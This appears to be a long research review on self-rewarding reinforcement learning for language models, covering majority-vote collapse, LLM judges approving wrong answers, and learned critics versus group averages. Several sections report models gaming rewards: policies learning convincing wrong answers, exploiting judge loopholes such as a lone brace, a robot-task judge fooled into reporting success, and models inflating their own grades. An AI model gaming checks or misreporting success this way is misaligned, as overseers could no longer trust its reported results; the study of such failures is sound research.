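Six hundred batches of 32 contain 19,200 problems, so training on the largest subset, which has 16,384 problems, used each one little more than once. Repeated sharpening of individual problems therefore can't have ruined that run, and something that all the problems have in common must have changed.

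### A model that answered 0 to everything

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, with rewards based on a majority vote over 16 rollouts. Accuracy rose for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model gave the same final answer, 0, to two questions that its reasoning had solved correctly. One asked for a sugar solution of a certain concentration in 100 grams of water, and the reasoning arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asked for the top speed of a wheel under a torque $\tau_0$ and a resistance $k\omega$, and the reasoning found $\tau_0/k$.

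All the rollouts agreed on 0, so the reward was 1.0 in both cases. The model could still do the physics, but it had learned that its boxed final answer need not depend on the question, since nothing in the reward connects the two. Once the rollouts in every group agree, GRPO no longer changes the policy.

Sharpening towards the original majority doesn't explain this. Nobody would expect 0 to be the most common first answer to a question about sucrose.

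### Why a shared parameter favours collapse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism for both the common answer and the effect of data set size. All the problems share the model's parameters, and some of those parameters move every answer in the same direction, such as towards short answers or a particular number. Training on every problem adds to the change in these parameters, while a parameter that matters for a single problem is changed only by training on that problem.

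The mathematical model has $N$ yes-or-no problems. Problem $i$ has the log-odds

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", a vote among three samples pushes the log-odds by

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

on average, towards "yes" when $p$ is above one half and towards "no" when it is below. Training on all the problems with step size $\eta$ then gives

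$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle,$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all the problems. The first term sharpens each problem separately, and it shrinks as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller part of the training. The second term doesn't depend on $N$.

When half the problems lean towards "yes" and half lean equally far towards "no", the average push is zero, but sampling noise always tilts the balance a little. After a slight shift towards "yes", the push from problems that lean that way grows and the push from those that lean towards "no" shrinks, provided that the problems are still undecided. For a vote of three, "undecided" means that $p$ lies between 0.21 and 0.79. The average push is then towards "yes", which enlarges the shift. Outside that range, the effect reverses and the shift dies away.

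The outcome is a race. If the individual problems become confident first, each keeps its own answer. If the common shift grows large enough before that, it flips the minority, and every problem ends with the same answer. More problems slow down the first process and leave the second as fast as before. Ding derives the number of problems at which the race tips over:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F^\star / F(a)\big)}$$

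Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random tilt, $a$ is the size of the log-odds at the start, and $F^\star$ is the largest value of $F$, reached at $p = 0.79$. Doubling the coupling cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter, while more confident starting answers raise that number. It depends only logarithmically on the amount of noise.

Simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ support this. Collapse began at around 189 problems when the favoured answers started at a probability of 0.54, at 536 when they started at 0.62, and at 8,740 when they started at 0.75. When they started above 0.79, no run collapsed, even with ten times as much training. The figure of 536 is near the threshold in the language model experiments, but this does not confirm the simulations, because $\lambda$ was a free choice and nobody has measured it in Qwen3.

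This model does not satisfy the theorem's assumption of steady progress. As $p$ approaches 1, the training signal on a problem weakens in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, and each update covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance. Because $\eta$ has no positive minimum, $p$ still approaches 1 but more slowly than geometrically.

### Tests on a small network, and their limits

Ding tested the mechanism on a two-layer Transformer trained to predict whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Brief training with labels brought its accuracy to about 80 to 90%, and training then continued with majority votes alone. One version collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

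A second version removes the common direction. It runs the network on the digits in their original order and again with the two halves swapped, then subtracts one result from the other, which cancels anything that shifts every answer equally. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added a shared bias back in, and once its effect was at least as large as that of a typical problem's own gradient, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that the common direction causes collapse in this network.

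The theory did less well at forecasting. Measurements on the network before reinforcement learning predicted the more common outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The measurements did rank the runs usefully: in 87% of pairs, they gave the higher risk to the run that collapsed. But one confident network, which should have been almost immune, collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The forecasts fell short partly because the couplings change during training. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

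The theory also conflicts with the earlier experiments on the effect of group size. It predicts that larger voting groups make collapse somewhat less likely, and in the simulations the critical number does rise, from 548 for GRPO with three samples to 1,557 with sixteen. But the Qwen3 runs with 16 and 32 rollouts collapsed sooner. Different step sizes could explain some of this, but the conflict is a reason not to apply the formula to language models unchanged.

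### Which models last longer

How long a model can train this way before it collapses depends heavily on what it learned earlier. He et al. propose using this as a test, and define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps under deliberately harsh settings, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with labels. The test needs 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for training each of them with labels for one pass.

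The test as defined requires labels, although the paper says it doesn't, because checking whether a reward agrees with the true one requires the true answer. Seven models are also a small sample for establishing a correlation, and the model families differ in many other ways. Still, early collapse in a short training run is probably a fair warning about a model.

Larger size does not protect a model from collapse. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B, and in another pair the 3B model stayed stable about 40 steps longer than the 8B one. The kind of earlier training matters more than size. In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, only the mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting without later collapsing.

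The researchers also tried to give a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, the preparation it lacked. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems with either full written reasoning or only final solutions. Under majority voting, the version trained on reasoning improved, but the solutions-only version did not. Training first on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gain but didn't help the solutions-only version. Fine-tuning on reasoning therefore helps, but it reintroduces outside supervision, because the researchers kept only reasoning that led to correct answers.

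### Checking instead of voting

A different signal, the model's own verdict on its solutions, lasted longer in Countdown, where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Checking a solution in this task is much easier than finding one. He et al. had Qwen3 models write solutions and then, under a separate prompt, judge whether each expression used each number once and equaled the target. The verdict was the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts' agreement with the truth dropped as the policy found solutions that the judge wrongly accepted. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, and true accuracy rose throughout.

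He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the model itself. The label makes the result sound more general than it is. The advantage comes from the task, since a model that can't find the right expression can still work out what a given one equals. Few questions about a photograph are so much easier to check than to answer. The model also needs to follow the checking instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

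### Stopping early and keeping the set small

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the decline, but the reward doesn't show when that is, because it approaches 1 both in a harmless run on 32 problems and in a collapse. A small labelled test set would be an easy way to detect the decline. Without one, it would be sensible to track the share of different questions that receive the same answer. This would have detected the problem in the model that answered 0, but it would miss a collapse in which the answers stay varied and are unrelated to the questions.

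That kind of collapse does occur. Ding added a bonus for variety among the answers in each batch. When this bonus had a large enough weight, none of 24 runs ended with the network giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had settled on an arbitrary rule that gave each answer about half the time.

Training on a model's own agreement has worked better on small data sets. These suit test-time training, in which a model adapts to the questions it has to answer. When He et al. trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and AIME 2024. The method is safe on 128 problems, but it can't replace labels on a data set of 17,000.

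Fixing the labels in advance might also help, but the evidence is mixed. Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of the true answers in a set of 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. Fixed wrong labels therefore seem less harmful than a majority vote that changes with the policy, although the remaining true labels must have helped. But when He and colleagues made 1,024 updates on a single set of rollouts with fixed majority labels, accuracy on all three competitions dropped to zero. That test was extreme because the policy kept training on outputs it would no longer have produced.

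### Two attempts at a better consensus

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, try to make the reward depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. They name a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem as the failure they want to avoid. Their method, CoVo, cuts each rollout into steps and, after each step, asks how probable the policy finds each of the answers that the group produced. Consistency, $C$, is the share of steps at which the rollout's own answer is the most probable. Volatility, $V$, is the position of the last step at which it isn't, as a fraction of the whole. Correct rollouts tend to have high consistency and low volatility. For the $n$ rollouts that share an answer, the reward is

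$$r = \frac{1}{n}\Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,\big(\cos V_i,\; \sin V_i\big) \Big\|,$$

plus a bonus for less predictable steps.

Volatility affects the reward much less than the formula's name suggests. For a single rollout, the length of the vector is $C$, whatever $V$ is. Volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between rollouts with the same answer, and then by at most 12%, because $V$ stays below 1 radian.

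CoVo should still resist the early stage of the collapse described above. As long as some rollouts answer 68.4, a rollout that calculates 68.4 and then writes 0 will have a lower consistency score, because its steps lead to 68.4 instead of its final answer. Once every rollout answers 0, consistency is 1 by definition because there is no other candidate. Only the bonus for unpredictable steps could then still change the policy. CoVo brought Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.2% on MATH, where GRPO with labels reached 51.8%, and it brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 68.2%, ahead of GRPO.

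Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for answers that survive a disturbance. The policy first produces a group of rollouts in the normal way. A temporary copy then takes one gradient step that lowers the probability of the tokens it was most confident about, and produces a second group. If an answer has the share $p_0$ in the first group and $p_1$ in the second, its score is the harmonic mean

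$$\frac{2 p_0 p_1}{p_0 + p_1},$$

and the answer with the highest score becomes the label. Rollouts with that answer earn 1, those with the original majority answer earn 0.5, and the rest earn 0.

In the bar-chart example, four of eight rollouts gave the wrong answer, 40, and three gave the correct answer, 30. If the disturbed copy answers 40 once and 30 three times, the scores are 0.20 and 0.375, and the correct answer wins. If the disturbed copy still gives 40 more often than 30, the wrong answer wins. This might well happen when the misreading comes from the way the model encodes the image, because both groups of rollouts start from the same picture.

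The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks after two passes through about 14,000 mathematics problems.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Dual Consensus | GRPO with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

The method helps most where voting has almost no effect. On the larger Qwen model, it adds only 0.7 points and remains 2.6 points behind training with labels. Training lasted only two passes, whereas the most stable voting run of He and colleagues collapsed after four, so these scores are stronger evidence that the method improves the labels than that it prevents collapse.

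### How far this carries over to images

All the long runs and tests of data set size described above use text, and the evidence from multimodal training is less direct. The clearest sign of sharpening comes from the experiments with a frozen judge, where majority voting raised average accuracy slightly but made it less likely that at least one of ten attempts was right. This pattern should appear when a policy concentrates on the answers it already gives most often. The falling label accuracy in VisPlay is weaker evidence, because its questions also became harder.

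The threshold of 128 to 512 problems may not apply to these models. MM-UPT improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B with sets of more than 2,000 questions. Either the runs ended before training began to fail, or that model can train on more problems than Qwen3-1.7B can. Multiple-choice questions need particular caution because a model can settle on "A" for every question even more easily than it can settle on 0. Shuffling the options separately for each rollout and counting votes by content instead of letter should remove that shortcut.

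Self-reward worked better in one long run with an image generator, where GvU's prompt-likelihood reward and its benchmark scores rose together for 12,000 steps. The prompt probably explains much of the difference, because it comes from outside the policy and changes with each example. No single image makes every prompt likely, so the generator can't earn a high reward by always producing the same image, as a model rewarded by vote can by always answering 0.

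## How wrong answers win a model's approval

Rewarding a model's own verdicts makes sense if recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one. A model that often fails a problem might still spot the error in a finished solution. Its approval would then go mostly to correct answers, so training for approval would raise accuracy. This worked in the Countdown puzzles. In many other tasks, however, a judge without an answer key can only assess whether an answer looks right, so training favours whichever wrong answers look most convincing.

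### Approval rises and accuracy does not

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests the idea on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen3 model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model, prompted as a judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as approval. DPO then trains the model to prefer approved answers to rejected ones, and the cycle runs a second time. Meanwhile, a program checks the model's answers to separate test questions against a hidden answer key. The key never appears in a prompt or affects training, so the audit is independent.

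To keep its accuracy low, the policy was made to answer in a short fixed format with its thinking mode switched off. On all 1,319 test questions, the 4B model's approval rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

Zhou froze the original judge and showed it the wrong answers from before and after training. It approved 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the judge had not simply become more lenient during training. The approved wrong answers became shorter on average, so padding does not explain the higher approval rate.

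A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers. The gap between approval and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, which shows that the judge's reward, not DPO alone, caused the inflation. Accuracy rose by only 0.03 in this control, so such short training could hardly have raised it much under any reward. The rise in approval under the judge's reward is therefore more informative than the flat accuracy.

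### Why the gap cannot exceed the error rate

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it approves) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it approves). The approval rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f,$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The first term counts wrong answers the judge approves, and the second counts correct answers it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge approves everything, in which case it equals the share of wrong answers.

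Before training, the 4B model had an accuracy of $a = 0.209$, and it approved correct answers at a rate of $t = 0.964$ and wrong answers at a rate of $f = 0.651$. Approved correct answers made up 0.201 of all answers and approved wrong answers 0.515, for an overall approval rate of 0.716. After training, in the most conservative of the three runs, $f$ was 0.906 and $t$ was almost unchanged at 0.965. With accuracy at about 0.20, approved correct answers made up 0.195 of the total and approved wrong answers 0.723, for an approval rate of 0.918. The gap between approval rate and accuracy averaged 0.735 over all three runs, close to the ceiling of about 0.80.

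The gap was already 0.51 before training, so the judge was poor from the start. Training then widened the gap by almost four fifths of the remaining distance to its maximum.

No experiment could falsify the version of the bound above, because an approval rate cannot exceed 1, although Zhou calls the bound falsifiable. A version that uses the policy's accuracy before training could fail if training made the policy less accurate. The bound is still useful for showing where a bad judge can do the most damage.

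| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short format | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, short format | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

With written reasoning, the judge still approved 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was small mainly because few answers were wrong, so the same judge could do more harm on harder problems.

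### Other judges accept the same mistakes

If the policy had learned only the quirks of its own judge, a different judge should reject the new wrong answers. Zhou had several models judge the 4B policy's answers without training any of them. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers each one approved in the most conservative run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
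| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The panel approves an answer only if all three members do, but it was barely stricter than Llama alone. Over three runs, it approved an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. If the members had made mistakes independently, the panel in the table would have approved about 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. The members therefore shared many mistakes even before training, and training raised the share of wrong answers that each of them approved.

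Zhou explains this with a shared signal $s$, which stands for how plausible an answer looks. If judge $i$ approves a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, and this probability never falls as $s$ rises, then

$$f_{\text{panel}} = \mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big] \;\ge\; f_1 f_2 f_3.$$

The judges tend to approve the same answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A majority vote has the same weakness, because a more plausible wrong answer is more likely to win each judge's vote.

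When a panel supplied the training reward, its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. Training a Qwen policy on the verdicts of a single outside judge, Llama, left a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the 4B model's own verdicts on the same 128 test questions. The gap is still large, but the result suggests that a stricter judge can reduce it.

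### Three inflated runs out of five

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. All five runs began with an approval rate of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.24. In three runs, approval rose to 0.81, 0.86 and 0.82. In the other two, approval ended at 0.60 and 0.64, and neither change was statistically significant. Accuracy stayed between 0.23 and 0.25 in all five.

In the three inflated runs, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The share of outputs that hit the length limit also rose, from 14% to between 40 and 44%. But Qwen's approved wrong answers had become shorter, so length is not a reliable warning sign. Since the five runs differed only in their random seeds, one clean run is poor evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

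Part of the explanation may be that a policy can exploit a flaw only after producing an output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using GRPO and text-only judges that compare answers with a reference. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. If the policy produces a pattern in 2% of its outputs and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern is rewarded about three times in a step of 256 rollouts. A pattern that appears half as often but is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about twice.

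In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern to spread always had the highest product, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six. All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems. If the judge accepts only one of eight rollouts, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65. If the judge accepts seven, each accepted rollout gets only +0.38.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy these patterns first. Otherwise, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A policy can make convincing arithmetic errors without being taught to. Before training, about half of the responses from Zhou's 4B policy were already wrong answers that its judge approved.

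### Answering before judging

The ordinary judge in Zhou's experiment already had instructions to solve the problem independently. Under a stricter prompt to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. Making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate (the answer under review), and approve only if the two matched, reduced this false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the candidate stayed in view throughout.

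The 0.012 figure comes from 128 questions and represents about one approved wrong answer. The result was similar in a larger test, where the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the candidate answers and approved about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B also judged better when it committed to an answer first, with a false-positive rate of 0.035.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of the steps. But the rule for approval changed too, because the judge could no longer approve an answer that differed from its own. The experiment does not separate these two changes.

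The remedy also prevented wrong answers from being rewarded during training. Over three runs in which the judge solved the problems blind, it approved none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

There is a simple limit on the errors that remain. A judge that approves only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself. Therefore

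$$f \le 1 - s_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. With an accuracy of 0.93, at most 7% of wrong answers could get through.

Committing to a solution first protects a judge from approving wrong answers only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems, using a judge's approval to choose among 16 candidate programs for each problem. Hidden tests then measured how many of the chosen programs worked. Committing first reduced the gap between approval and the share of programs that worked from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

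The answers must also be easy to match. Two numbers either agree or differ, but two good captions of the same photograph may share few words. Comparing captions therefore takes another judgment about meaning, which a policy could also learn to exploit.

Finally, the judge's errors must be largely independent of the policy's. If the judge is the current policy under the same prompt, its probability of committing to an answer is the policy's probability of giving that answer. The average reward then becomes the frequency reward, with the same risk of collapse. Zhou's set-up avoided this because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, confined to the short format, solved about 20%. A model that reasons fully in both roles would not have this gap in accuracy. In the Gemma runs that tested the remedy, the solver was Qwen3-4B, so the reward came from outside the policy.

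### When judge and policy share an encoder

It is harder to make a judge independent of the policy when the task involves images. On the bar chart with the misread axis, a judge with the same visual encoder as the policy may also read 60 instead of 30 and approve the policy's wrong answer.

Suppose the policy and the judge each get 80% of such questions right, but on 15% of all questions the shared encoder leads both to the same wrong answer. The judge then approves at least 75% of the policy's wrong answers. If their errors were independent, it could approve at most 20%. Having the judge commit to its own answer first does not prevent the shared errors, because the judge makes the mistake before it evaluates the candidate.

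How often this happens depends on where visual mistakes arise. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two vision-language models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. They then trained small classifiers to test whether the models' internal image vectors still favoured the correct property over its alternatives. They estimate that these vectors contained the necessary information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

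In most of these cases, the model had the information and failed to use it. A differently worded question, or a closer look at the right region, might recover it. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object, they corrected errors of this kind twice as often as errors where the classifiers found no evidence. But a judge with the same weights could fail in the same way. The study also covers only simple properties of single objects, so it provides little evidence about how models read a chart's scale.

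*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* divides judges' mistakes more directly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) paired correct responses with copies that changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, but kept the reasoning plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct response in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% of all comparisons, it failed and also gave a wrong answer when asked directly about the image. In another 16.4%, it answered the direct question correctly but still misjudged the responses.

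Committing first could help with the second kind of failure, where the judge sees the detail correctly but follows the response. It would not obviously help with the first kind, which is probably more common in self-judging than these figures suggest, because the policy's errors concentrate on images the model itself misreads. Park and colleagues reduced both kinds by training a different judge, Flex-Judge-VL-7B, to rank correct responses above altered ones, which cut its total error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%.

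No experiment here measures how often a vision-language policy and its own judge give the same wrong answer. Until someone measures this, the fall to 0.012 should not be expected to carry over to images.

### Explanations that sway visual judges

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) tested 14 vision-language judges on the same images, questions and answers, varying only the explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with an ordinary justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberate persuasion techniques had no greater effect. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

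Lack of knowledge only partly explained the judges' errors. The judges answered 93.2% of a set of easy questions correctly themselves, yet persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers on that set from 84% to 77%. In a separate test on questions about objects in everyday scenes, an explanation lowered the rejection rate from 73.0% to 57.5%. A red box around the wrong object lowered it further, to 50.3%. Some vision-language models mark regions with boxes to show their evidence, so a policy could learn to use boxes to persuade a judge.

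Cai and colleagues found that the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, and that their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change on average, so they had mostly become more lenient. If explanations make a judge equally lenient towards all rollouts, GRPO cancels the effect by subtracting the group's average reward. But some rollouts contain more persuasive explanations than others, and those would still gain relative to the rest.

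Telling judges to answer the question first raised their rejection rate for wrong answers by a relative 13%, or only a few percentage points. That is far less than Zhou's result, perhaps because these judges could still approve an answer that differed from their own. Telling them to judge conservatively worked better, raising the rate by a relative 25%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B and fell by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

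### Vision-language judges under training pressure

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a clear case of a policy gaming a visual judge. A vision-language model gave a reward whenever it judged that a simulated robot had completed a nut-assembly task. The judge often reported success too early, so the predicted reward rose during training even though the robot never completed the task.

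A judge can also do better than a cruder check. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse risky requests about images. Their basic reward compared keywords with a reference answer. Adding a reward for visual evidence, which a program also checked by keywords, increased the rate of reward hacking at all four model sizes, for example from 25.5% to 27.7% at 2B and from 11.9% to 14.1% at 32B. A model could earn the extra reward by naming objects without identifying them in the image.

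On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues used a separate vision-language judge to check the evidence, and reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This result only weakly favours judges, because the task changed along with the method of checking. The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also both the judge in training and the evaluator that identified reward hacking, so it could have missed reward hacking that exploited its own flaws.

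Policies that generate images can also mislead a judge by writing text in the picture. *SCAM* (2025) tested vision-language models on photographs containing misleading words, such as the name of a different object, and found that the words often changed the models' answers. It traced the weakness to the visual encoders and found that larger language models reduce it. People added the words, and no generator was trained on the models' answers, so the experiment shows that the loophole exists but not how readily a policy would learn to exploit it.

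### Self-preference and inflated grades

Judges may also favour text they wrote themselves. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. The researchers adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was and how good each writer was, but all 12 models still favoured their own captions, with or without human-written references to compare against. Qwen-based models also tended to favour one another, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors, possibly because these models share components or training data. The adjusted scores are in standard deviations, so they do not show how many points a model gains in practice.

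In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 vision-language models graded one another's conversations, and each favoured itself, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. The judges' average grades ranged from 40 to 72, so the choice of judge affected the grade much more than self-preference did. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of text judges favouring models from their own family.

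A panel helps more with self-preference than with the shared mistakes in Zhou's experiment. Koyama and colleagues' panel of five judges had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone, and agreed with human ratings about as well. Self-preference should matter less in GRPO because all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for that policy's writing cancels out. The bonus would still matter if it increased with the probability the judge assigned to the text, since training would then sharpen the policy.

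Grade inflation is more direct, because the model learns to write a higher grade regardless of its answer. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment classification, arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In one version, the model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external score. A third version used the external score without any self-grading.

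Training changed how the model graded its answers as well as the answers themselves, so the easiest way to raise its reward was to give itself a higher grade. On summaries, Llama's reward reached about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05. When the external score was used as the reward instead, that score was 0.20. The model's own grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on sentiment, where it is clearer whether an answer is right.

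Even when the model's grade for itself had no effect on the reward, it exceeded the external score on summaries by about 0.55. Africa and Ting call this overconfidence, but the external score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary can score low. The difference between the two versions' gaps is therefore better evidence of inflation than the size of either gap. Inflation did not always stop the model from doing the task, since Mistral-7B still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

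## Learned value critics compared with group averages

The failures described so far come from the reward. The choice between a value critic and a group average is a separate one that affects how quickly a policy learns from whatever reward it gets. A critic can credit some steps of a rollout more than others and usually makes updates less noisy, but its errors can bias them. A group average avoids that risk but gives every token in a rollout the same credit.

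### One estimate per question or one per token

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that a group average is a simple value estimate. The mean reward of the other rollouts in a group estimates the policy's chance of success before it has written anything. GRPO also includes the rollout's own reward in the mean, but this only scales every advantage by the same factor (7/8 in a group of eight) before the division by the standard deviation. Unlike a group average, a critic can update its estimate as the rollout is written.

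However, critics' forecasts are often not very accurate. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) generated 16 continuations of each of 256 partial solutions and compared two estimates with the average final reward. The critic's forecast from the partial solution was off by 0.211 on average, which is a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean of the critic's later forecasts across the continuations was off by 0.065, but this figure understates the error because the mean used a continuation's final reward whenever the critic had not made a later forecast for it.

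### Three reasons for dropping the critic

The usual argument for group averages in language models is that the policy starts out strong, the only reward comes at the end, and sampling more answers to the same question takes little compute. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) tested GRPO in *Learning Without Critics?* on five simulated control tasks, where most of these conditions do not hold. On four of the tasks, PPO with a value critic clearly beat every method without one. The exception was CartPole, a short balancing task on which PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse.

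The comparison put GRPO at a disadvantage. Each group contained episodes with different random starting positions, so an episode could score above the group average just by starting in a better position. PPO also discounted later rewards and updated after every 128 steps, while the other methods used whole episodes without discounting. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, none of the methods without a critic learned until the researchers added discounting.

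There is also a theoretical argument that language models need a critic less. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) observes that the gradient flows backwards through the attention layers, from later tokens to the model's internal states at earlier ones. In a simplified model with continuous actions, this backward signal equals, on average, the slope of the value function. With real tokens, sampling interrupts part of the path, and the paper bounds the missing part by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log M}$, where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that token and $M$ is the vocabulary size.

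The bound is tight where the policy is nearly certain of its next token, but loose where it has real alternatives, which is often where a rollout goes wrong. PPO's gradient also passes through the same attention layers, so the argument helps explain why training works without a critic, but does not explain why a critic would add nothing.

### More than 1,200 training runs

*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, by Wei and colleagues, is the fullest test of learned critics against group averages. It compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy objective and the same number of rollouts per update, and every task gave a single reward at the end. The rollouts in each GRPO group shared a starting state, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier control study.

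They also varied how much PPO relied on its critic. For a rollout of $H$ steps they set

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H},$$

so that the actual outcome has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the advantage of the first token. That weight is 0.00005 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 1.5. A low $\alpha$ therefore means heavy reliance on the critic's forecasts.

The language models were Qwen2.5-3B, trained on mathematics problems, and Qwen3.5-4B, trained to complete tasks by running commands in a terminal. The table gives average test scores, and batch size is the number of rollouts per update.

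| Task | Batch | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
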